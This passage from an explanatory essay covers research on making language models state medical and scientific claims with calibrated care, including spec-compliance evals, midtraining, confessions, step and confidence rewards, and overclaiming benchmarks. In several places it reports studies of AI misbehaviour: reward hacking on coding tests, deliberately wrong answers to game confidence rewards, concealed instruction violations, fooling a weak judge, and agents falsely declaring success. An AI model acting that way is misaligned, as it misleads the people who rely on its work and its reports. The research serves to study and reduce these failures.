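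Other parts of the Model Spec could let spin through. By default, the model should not express its own uncertainty in percentages or confidence intervals, and a model that applied this too broadly might also leave out the trial's interval. If someone asks for a translation, the model should not change anything else. In a conversation it may warn the user about a problem in the text, but if a program will process the output, it should translate "at least as effective" without comment. This is reasonable for a translator, but a model can then follow the Model Spec fully and still pass on an overclaim.

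According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would matter if a user asked why fulvestrant works better than anastrozole. The notes also show commercial pressure on wording. In March 2026, in response to user feedback, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer unnecessary caveats and less overly declarative phrasing. Both changes could make a model more careful, as long as the caveats it drops are unnecessary.

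### Whether models follow the documents

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They tested 225 of its clauses with 596 short conversations, and wrote a brief guide to what counted as compliance in each one. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

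| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 15-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Thinking is too large to be chance, but the 2-point difference between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking could easily be. The newer models improved in honesty and in most other areas. But they also differ from the older ones in data, size and training, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the document. Part of the improvement comes from testing older models against rules that OpenAI wrote later, though the company thinks this effect is small.

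The evaluation also used fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to show much about any single behaviour. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday requests and did not weight them by importance. A model could comply 87% of the time overall and still put a positive spin on most trials that found no effect.

Researchers outside the companies have begun similar checks. *SpecEval* (2025) mainly tests whether a model's answers follow its own developer's document, as judged by the same model. This is a modest requirement, since a model may miss faults in its own answers. The researchers also tried judges and documents from other companies.

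OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. It also acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Training on documents about a model's values

Developers can teach a model a written standard by training it on many documents that describe the standard, such as articles and stories about an assistant that follows it. They usually do this between pretraining and post-training, in a stage called midtraining. They hope the model will adopt the values in the documents and apply them in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

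*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where a model sends ships on trading runs. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. They then tested a model with about 110 billion parameters on choices where the motives conflicted.

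| What the documents described | Followed that motive after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% of examples favoured the other |
|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximising profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents had a strong effect, but a few contrary examples largely reversed it. The model that had stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its standards is a poor way to find out whether it will apply them.

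Examples of medical summaries may be ambiguous in the same way. A careful writer and a promoter will both report that a treatment worked when the trial succeeds, and their summaries will differ only when the results are null or uncertain. If raters preferred spun summaries of a few null trials, those examples might outweigh a large collection of documents about honesty. A small number of careful examples might also have a large effect. These are inferences from a game about ships, and Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

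The models also had trouble with rules that post-training did not demonstrate. The post-training examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on the documents raised the share of choices that followed the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without demonstrating them. A developer who wants to prevent spin should therefore probably show the model an example of each kind of spin, such as an emphasised subgroup or a dropped caveat, instead of relying on a general statement about honesty.

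Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In another model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points when the researchers trained the model on worked examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model says it believes and how it learns. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start to misbehave in other ways. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model then expressed this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never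 read the documents. Its overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

The same method worked when the documents linked cheating to ethical views that the model had not already associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents create new associations more reliably than they override existing ones. This is discouraging for attempts to reduce spin, because a model trained on medical abstracts has probably already learned to expect a favourable conclusion after a null result.

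Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues, cited by Jose and Stastny, found no benefit from adding such documents to training on conversations that follow a constitution. Jose and Stastny also cite a newer study by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects often did not survive later training. But Kutasov and colleagues, cited by Baines and colleagues, found that some effects last through both further training on examples and reinforcement learning. Documents about values may help, but developers should not rely on them alone.

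### Training models to confess

A model can also learn to report its own shortcomings. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could write a report after each answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

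Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of those violations.

In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge of its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate over the same period. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is easier to produce than a consistent false story.

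Confessions might help with research agents like those Trehan and Chopra studied, which declared success after failed experiments. An agent could admit in a separate report that its baseline did not work. But most of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that considers "at least as effective" an acceptable summary of the fulvestrant trial would not report the phrase as a mistake.

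A confession also leaves the answer unchanged, so it protects a reader only if someone asks for it and acts on it. If a developer used confessions as critiques and penalised the main answer for each admitted fault, training would again reward the model for hiding its faults. Confessions are therefore better suited to monitoring a model than to correcting it directly.

### A critic that learned from the same text

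These methods mostly rely on a model to interpret the standard, and that model learned from the same kind of text as the model it judges. Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude in human terms partly because they expect it to reason with human concepts, having been trained on human writing. Those concepts may include the medical literature's idea of an acceptable conclusion. Authors, reviewers and editors have all let "at least as effective" pass, so a critic model might judge the phrase calibrated even if the developer's written standard is demanding.

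Shared blind spots would also be hard to notice. In the earlier example, the critic missed 10% of the spun conclusions, which left 5.8% of all conclusions spun. A second critic that made independent mistakes would reduce this to about 0.6%, but one with the same blind spots would leave it at 5.8%, and neither critic would detect the remaining spin. OpenAI's evaluation has some of this risk, because GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the model with the highest score. Guo and Wolfe reduced the risk by having people label sample answers and checking that the grader's output matched those labels.

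However, the corpus also contains the higher standard, in statistics textbooks, reporting guidelines and papers about spin. Joshi and colleagues' experiment with a small set of truthful answers suggests that a little training can get a model to apply a standard it has already learned. If so, the constitution mainly specifies which of the standards in the corpus the model should apply.

This reply works better when the principle leaves less to the critic's judgement. In the survey of robotic physiotherapy, human raters agreed well on whether an abstract mentioned adverse events but poorly on whether its authors were too enthusiastic. A critic has little room for optimism when it only has to check whether a confidence interval includes a worse result for the new drug, but much more when it has to decide whether the emphasis is fair. The objection is therefore weak for claims about a reported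 primary outcome but strong for emphasis and borderline wording.

If critics inherit the habits of the literature, they should mostly miss overclaims written in the phrases that authors use most. A developer could test this by writing the same overclaim in a common way and an unusual way. If the critic caught "fulvestrant cannot be worse than anastrozole" but accepted "at least as effective", it would be responding to how familiar the wording was. The developer could then add a narrow rule for "at least as effective".

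## Rewarding sound reasoning steps and honest confidence

A critic is more reliable when it has something narrow to check, so a developer can ask a model to reason in steps and reward each sound step. The developer can also ask the model how confident it is, and design the reward so that an honest answer scores highest. Researchers have tested both methods mainly on mathematics and factual questions, where they already have the right answers. It is much harder to decide what counts as right in medicine.

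### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, and process supervision rewards it for each step of its reasoning. The difference matters most when bad reasoning leads to a right answer. For example, outcome supervision would reward a model for correctly reporting that a trial found no significant benefit, even if the model got there only by mistaking a secondary outcome for the primary one.

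*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school math problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. Human raters marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers used these marks to train a model that scores steps. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

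| Method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer, then a majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then a majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then selection by a scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then selection by a scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The top two methods produced about the same number of wrong answers, but reasoning errors were more common in the model rewarded only for its final answers. The reasoning error rates are imprecise. The 3.5% rate, for instance, falls to 0.5% if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 6.5% if one is enough.

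Surprisingly, the scorer trained only on final answers gave ratings that agreed more closely with the human judgements of each step than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. One likely reason is that the answers were whole numbers, which faulty reasoning seldom reaches by luck. A question such as "Does the treatment work?" has only two answers, so faulty reasoning will often reach the right one, and a scorer trained only on final answers would probably learn much less about sound steps.

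### Training a model to score steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People gave 800,000 labels to the steps in 75,000 solutions, rating each step positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so five steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give a score of 77%.

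To test the scorer, Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. The kept solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step scorer chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two scorers had been trained on different solutions, the researchers also compared smaller scorers trained on identical solutions, and process supervision again gave better results.

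They also needed fewer labels when they chose which solutions to label. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing mostly solutions that were wrong but that an earlier scorer had rated highly was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. For medical text, the equivalent would be spun conclusions that the current checker accepts.

### Step labels from a proof checker

Human labels are expensive, and scorers trained on them may not work well on new material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step scorers typically fail on problems harder than the standard benchmarks, and do worse than models that write critiques.

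In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) replaced the human raters with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean's formal language. If Lean accepted the formal step, the ordinary-language step got the label "correct". The first step that failed, and every step after it, got the label "incorrect". This method produced 152,005 labels.

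The researchers used the Lean labels to train a model with 4 billion parameters that reads only ordinary language. It labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 new proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels reached 60.3%. The Lean labels also gave better results on three of four other benchmarks, but on the fourth the human labels gave a score of 83.0, against 74.9 for the Lean labels. Rewarding the model for solving problems left its checking score almost unchanged at 48.3%, which suggests that developers have to train checking directly.

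The reward also made it hard to score well by giving every step the same label. For proofs with an error, the main part of the reward was the share of correct steps the model recognised multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it caught. A model that called every step correct would usually get zero for this part, and so would one that called every step incorrect if the proof began with a sound step. A similar reward for medical conclusions would discourage a checker from objecting to everything.

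However, the labels themselves contained errors, mostly sound proofs labelled incorrect. When a judge model reviewed a sample, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics was sound and only the translation into Lean had failed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the categories where this happened most, but in each of the two largest remaining categories the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A pass from a mechanical checker is therefore much stronger evidence that the reasoning is sound than a failure is that it is flawed.

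### Step rewards in biology

Biology has no proof checker, so in *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score reasoning steps without one. The questions included whether reducing the activity of one gene in a type of cell changes the activity of another. Their dataset gave the final answers but no correct reasoning, so they estimated which steps were sound in two ways. An AI judge that had seen the recorded answer rated each step. Smaller models also continued the reasoning from each step several times, and the step counted as sound if at least half of the continuations reached the recorded answer. The researchers then combined these labels by majority vote.

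The researchers used the scorer to choose among eight attempts at each question. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of true cases a method finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. On a type of cell absent from the scorer's training data, F1 was 64.0, compared with 55.6 for a majority vote and 53.2 for a single attempt. Scorers trained on Lightman and colleagues' mathematics labels reached only about 57.5, so skill at checking steps transferred only partly from mathematics to biology.

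These scores are for final answers, and no experts checked whether the chosen reasoning was better. Chan and colleagues also warn that a scorer trained on such labels may copy the systematic errors of the models that produced the labels. They reduced the noise by giving more weight to labels the models agreed on. But if all the models labelled a spun conclusion acceptable, their agreement would make that label look more reliable.

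### The steps behind a medical conclusion

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method to fields where a program can check parts of an argument but not all of it. A trial report is a good example of such an argument. The table breaks the fulvestrant trial's conclusion into steps that a developer could reward.

| Step | In the fulvestrant trial | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the planned primary outcome | Time until the disease progressed | Look it up in a registry or the trial's plan |
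| Check that the article reports the same outcome | The report and the plan should match | Compare them, with judgement if the wording differs |
| Read the result and its interval | 0.92, from 0.74 to 1.14 | Compare with the article's tables |
| Check that the numbers agree | The interval implies an estimate of 0.92 and P of about .44, close to the reported .43 | Calculate |
| Find any noninferiority margin | None in the abstract | Look it up in a registry or the trial's plan |
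| Compare the claim with the interval | "At least as effective" needs a ratio of 1 or below, so it goes too far | Calculate, after deciding what the words mean |
| Judge emphasis, scope and causal language | The remark that end points favoured fulvestrant rests on secondary outcomes | Use judgement |

A registry can reveal a switched outcome that the article doesn't disclose, as it did for many of the acupuncture trials that Won and colleagues checked. The check should use the entry as it stood before the trial began, since researchers can edit entries later. Older trials may have no entry, in which case the right label for the step is "unknown".

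Some failures will be false alarms, as they were with Lean. If the registry lists "progression-free survival" and the article reports "time to progression", a program would find a mismatch. The researchers could have switched outcomes, since only progression-free survival counts deaths, or they might have used the terms loosely. A developer could let the program approve exact matches and send the rest to a person.

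Someone must decide what the words of a medical claim mean before a program can check it, just as someone must translate a proof into Lean before Lean can check it. If "at least as effective" means a hazard ratio of 1 or below, checking the claim takes only arithmetic. But a specialist might read the phrase as a claim of noninferiority, which would require a different calculation. The checker therefore needs an agreed list of common phrases and the range of values each one requires.

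How the developer combines the scores also matters. Suppose a checker gives four factual steps a 99% chance each of being correct and the final judgement only 50%. The average is 89%, which looks good, but the product is 48%. The product is the better choice here because a model can read an interval correctly and still write a spun conclusion.

### Making wrong guesses costly

Checking the steps shows whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but a careful model should also be honest about how likely its claims are to be true. Right-or-wrong grading discourages this by rewarding guesses, so Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that gives a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is:

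p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% a mistake loses 1 point, at 75% it loses 3, and at 90% it loses 9. The Osborne trial alone gives about a 78% chance that fulvestrant delays progression at least as well as anastrozole. A model should therefore make that claim at a threshold of 75%, but not at 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because developers will keep optimising for guessing if only a few specialist tests penalise it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from late 2025. They had each model answer every question twice and counted the result as an abstention if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from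 about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from about 71% to 61%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the more careful version lower. With a penalty of 1 point per mistake, the careful version scores higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.43 for the original.

Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

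### A reward for stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is *p*, then:

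average reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence. It is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest, at p², when the model is honest. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36. Stating 95% or 25% gives about 0.24, because the reward penalizes overstatement and understatement equally.

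The model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because *p*² rises with *p*. This depends on the added *c*. Without it, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average, but it could score 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this trick confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and find that it can happen in training on real datasets. Some rewards allow it even when they include a point for a right answer. For example, if a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, a model earns more reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

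Tan and colleagues also proved that rewards of this kind are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. Suppose a developer draws a threshold at random for each question, and the model answers only if its stated confidence is higher. By stating a confidence, the model decides in advance which thresholds to accept. If the probability of drawing a threshold t is proportional to 1 − t, so that low thresholds are more likely than high ones, the average score is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

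A developer worried about overclaiming can choose a reward that penalises it more. With one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, if the true chance is 60%, claiming 80% lowers the average reward about twice as much as claiming 40%. The model still earns the most reward on average by giving its honest estimate. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards tended more towards underconfidence than models trained with the other rewards.

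### What confidence rewards achieve in practice

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model could not always know the answer. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares ordinary right-or-wrong rewards with the confidence reward and gives calibration error in percentage points.

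| Training | Accuracy on the same kind of task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact questions: none | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Fact questions: right or wrong | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Fact questions: confidence reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics: right or wrong | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
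| Mathematics: confidence reward | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on new tasks, although an error of 21 to 25 points is still large. Right-or-wrong rewards made calibration on new tasks worse than it was before training.

The model's confidence matched how often it was right better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. After training on the fact questions, the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. It also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

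Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions did. When the researchers asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 9 points even without that analysis.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has special knowledge of when its own answers are right. They trained Llama3 70B to predict which questions it would answer correctly, and its predictions were correct 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was correct 78.2% of the time. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the past successes and failures of eight models, and it predicted each model's results better than predictors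 trained on that model alone.

This suggests that a model learns honest confidence largely from a record of which answers were right. The predictors worked well on models they had not been trained on but less well on new datasets. Adjusting them with 5% of the new dataset restored their calibration. So a developer might need only a modest number of medical claims with known outcomes to adjust a model trained on other subjects, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this on research conclusions.

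Confidence rewards address only part of what makes a claim careful. In these experiments the model stated its confidence separately from its answer, so it could write "fulvestrant is at least as effective" and add 78% at the end. The reward does not make it reword the sentence. It also does not discourage selective emphasis, because a model can be perfectly calibrated about secondary outcomes and never mention the primary one. A developer would need step rewards to discourage that. *RL-ARC* (2026) brings confidence rewards and step rewards closer together by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

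### When "correct" means "published"

All of these rewards depend on what the developer counts as correct. In medicine, the easiest choice is the published conclusion, because every article has one. But a model trained that way would learn to calibrate its confidence to those conclusions, including any spin in them.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the abstracts of 58 out of 100 null trials present the treatment as beneficial, but later trials confirm a benefit for only 20. For a typical trial in this group, the reward c − (q − c)² favours these replies:

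| What counts as correct | Best answer | Best stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the abstract | The treatment works | 58% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with later trials | The treatment does not work | 80% | 0.64 |

If agreement with the abstract counts as correct, a model that honestly gives the treatment a 20% chance of working earns only 0.19, because its estimate is 38 points away from the rate of favourable abstracts. The scoring rule works as intended, but it rewards the model for estimating how often abstracts are favourable rather than how likely the treatment is to work. Kalai and colleagues' penalties would have the same problem, since at a threshold of 50% the model would score best by claiming that the treatment works.

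Step rewards can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer used Chan and colleagues' method on the fulvestrant trial, with the published conclusion as the recorded answer. Steps about the longer responses on fulvestrant would count as sound because they would often lead to "at least as effective", while steps about the interval extending to 1.14 would count as mistakes because they would seldom lead there. The model would learn to reason toward the spin in the published conclusion.

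Lean avoids this problem because it checks proofs against the rules of logic, not against what mathematicians have published. The medical equivalents, trial registries and calculations, can show whether a conclusion fits the trial's plan and numbers, but not whether the treatment works.

### Later trials and forecasts as targets

To learn how likely treatments are to work, a model needs results from replications or larger later trials. The developer should use a later trial's estimate and confidence interval rather than its stated conclusion, which may also overstate the treatment's benefit.

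Even a good later trial may not show whether a claim is true. The sister trial of fulvestrant, for example, left it unclear whether the claim "at least as effective" is true, so the developer could not set *c* to 1 or 0.

Forecasting a specific result avoids this difficulty. The developer could give a model the results of the Osborne trial and ask whether the sister trial's hazard ratio will be below 1. If all effects were equally likely beforehand, the honest answer is about 71%. This is lower than the 78% chance that fulvestrant really is at least as good, because the second trial has its own random error. The hazard ratio was 0.98, so the answer turned out to be yes.

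But one result is a poor guide to honesty. A model that had claimed 95% would have scored almost 1.00 on this forecast, compared with 0.92 for the honest 71%. Honest forecasts score higher only on average. If every forecast were like this one, it would take nearly 60 independent results for the honest model to be ahead by two standard errors.

Such results are scarce in medicine. Damani and colleagues used thousands of questions, but many treatments never get a second comparable trial. Those that do are probably unusual, because researchers and companies tend to keep testing treatments that looked promising. A model trained on them might be too optimistic about other treatments.

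They are also slow to arrive, since a large trial can take years. A developer could use old pairs of trials instead, but the later trial's result may be in the model's training data, and the model could reproduce it rather than predict it. Forecasts of trials that are still running avoid that risk. Registries list many such trials with their primary outcomes and expected completion dates, so a developer could collect forecasts now and reward the model as results come in.

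Simulated trials could fill part of the gap. A developer can choose the true effect of an imaginary drug, generate results with a computer and reward the model for stating how likely the drug is to work. This would provide unlimited examples with known answers. But the developer would have to decide how often imaginary drugs work, and the model's confidence about real drugs would be only as accurate as that assumption.

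A developer can also use different targets for different parts of a conclusion. Developers can use registries and calculations to check immediately whether the wording fits the trial's plan and confidence interval, so these checks could supply most of the training. They could then use the few results from later trials to adjust the model's confidence that treatments work, much as Xiao and colleagues used a small sample of a new dataset to adjust their predictors.

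## How to check that a model is more careful than its corpus

A model can learn to score well in training without making more careful claims, so a developer needs a separate test. A fair test gives the model and human writers the same task. For example, the model could read the methods and results of a trial and write a conclusion. Raters could then compare it with the published conclusion, without knowing which is which. They need a standard that doesn't depend on how the medical literature interprets results, or a model will score well for agreeing with spin. The test should also count claims that are too weak as errors, along with claims that are too strong.

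### Counting errors in both directions

A test might have 100 claims, 50 that the evidence supports and 50 that it doesn't. The writer can state each claim plainly or hedge it. The table compares a model that hedges everything with a more selective one. The last row shows hypothetical authors who overclaim at the 58% rate Boutron and colleagues found in null trials.

| Writer | Supported claims stated plainly | Unsupported claims stated plainly | Difference between the rates |
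|---|---|---|---|
| Model that hedges everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 points |
| Selective model | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70 points |
| Human authors | 48 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 38 points |

A spin rate counts only the unsupported claims that a writer states plainly, so the model that hedges everything ranks first, even though its readers could not tell its supported claims from the others. The difference between the rates measures how well a writer distinguishes the two kinds of claim. By this measure, the selective model is best and the human authors come second.

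The selective model makes 10 overclaims and 5 needless hedges, while the model that always hedges makes no overclaims but 50 needless hedges. Constant hedging does less harm only if an overclaim is more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless hedge.

The total number of errors also depends on the mix of claims. If the evidence supported only 10 of the 100 claims, the selective model would make 18 overclaims and 1 needless hedge at the same rates. That is almost twice the 10 errors made by constant hedging, although the selective model would be just as good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. A test should therefore report the rates of overclaiming and needless hedging separately instead of adding up the errors.

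A model could also lower its spin rate by giving numbers without a conclusion, or by adding "may" to a sentence that still emphasises a secondary outcome. To prevent this, the test should require the model to answer the question the trial was designed to settle.

Some published tests have the same weakness as a spin rate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions where abstaining is the only correct response, so a program that always abstained would score 100%. A separate set of 50 questions included some that the models could answer. On that set, telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when unsure eliminated their wrong answers, but they also declined 10% of the answerable questions.

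### What each yardstick can establish

No single yardstick covers every part of a careful claim.

| Yardstick | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched abstracts, with and without spin | Whether wording changes a model's judgement | Whether either version is right |
| The paper's own evidence | Whether a claim goes beyond the reported results | Results that the authors left out |
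| Trial registries | Whether the authors changed the primary outcome | Spin in a trial that followed its plan |
| Replications | Whether a finding holds in new data | Whether the original claim was reasonable at the time |
| Trials that finish after the model's training | Whether the model's confidence is justified | Selective emphasis and scope |

An experiment with matched abstracts showed that spin sways models more than clinicians, but the neutral abstracts also reported different results from the spun ones. A better pair would have the same numbers and differ only in wording. The tester could then work out from the confidence interval how strong the conclusion should be, and check whether the model's rating was too high or too low.

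### Scoring claims against a paper's own evidence

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test of overclaiming so far, using 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. For each claim, eight language models selected the relevant passages, tables and figures from the paper, then scored how far the claim went beyond this evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored each claim once from the paper alone and again after reading each peer review. The reviews raised scores slightly, by an average of 0.028.

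To check the scores, two researchers each rated 30 claims. Agreement between the human ratings and the models' scores was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for such a subjective judgement, but the researchers rated only a tiny share of the claims.

James and colleagues then tested whether other models could predict the panel's average score. For the best models without special training, agreement with the panel was 0.49 out of 1. Training raised the agreement of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.32 to 0.58. But the panel consists of language models, so a model could score well by learning the panel's mistakes.

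In a small demonstration, one paper's claims were reworded with its evidence unchanged. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof, while one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The scorer responded to wording, at least in this example.

The scale cannot record that a claim is too weak. A model that began every sentence with "Our observations suggest" would probably score well, just as constant hedging produces a perfect spin rate. A medical version would need a scale that runs from understatement to overstatement. The method also depends on the paper reporting its evidence fully and honestly, since it measures whether a claim fits the paper, not whether the claim is true.

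### Predicting which findings will replicate

A replication repeats a study on new data, so its result does not depend on how the original paper described its findings. But whether it counts as a success depends on the definition used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compared 13 definitions, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The choice of definition could therefore change whether a model looks well calibrated. The tester should choose the definition in advance, or ask the model to predict the effect size instead.

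The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (q − c)², where *q* is the forecast and *c* is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Damani and colleagues used the same squared penalty to reward honest confidence.

If half the findings replicate, a forecaster who gives every finding a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster might correctly give half the findings an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better score of 0.16, because the forecasts also separate strong findings from weak ones. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that human prediction markets were too optimistic about 70 replications.

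The Center for Open Science ran a public competition for automated forecasts and reported the results in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The last column compares the 20% of claims with the highest forecasts to the 20% with the lowest.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference in replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
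| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% against 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

The forecasts now contain useful information, but the figures overstate their accuracy because the organisers used each team's best set of predictions. The third round is the most relevant to careful claims. It switched from social and behavioural science in general to research on health behaviour, and the claims that the teams were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had learned to expect the higher replication rates of earlier rounds (52% and 55%, compared with 46% in the third). With only 41 claims, chance may also have played a part.

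People have done reasonably well at this task. Jones (2026), who covered a large US replication project for *Nature*, reports that human forecasters were right 76% to 78% of the time at their best, and that the project's automated methods did badly but newer AI systems do far better. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science was more cautious, and told Zimmer (2026) for the *New York Times* that the AI predictions were "still not that impressive".

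People and programs together may predict replication results better than programs alone. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, set up markets in which people and automated traders bet on the results of 30 replications before those results were public. The mixed markets generally did at least as well as the automated ones, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so the differences between fields mean little.

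### Predicting trials that have not reported

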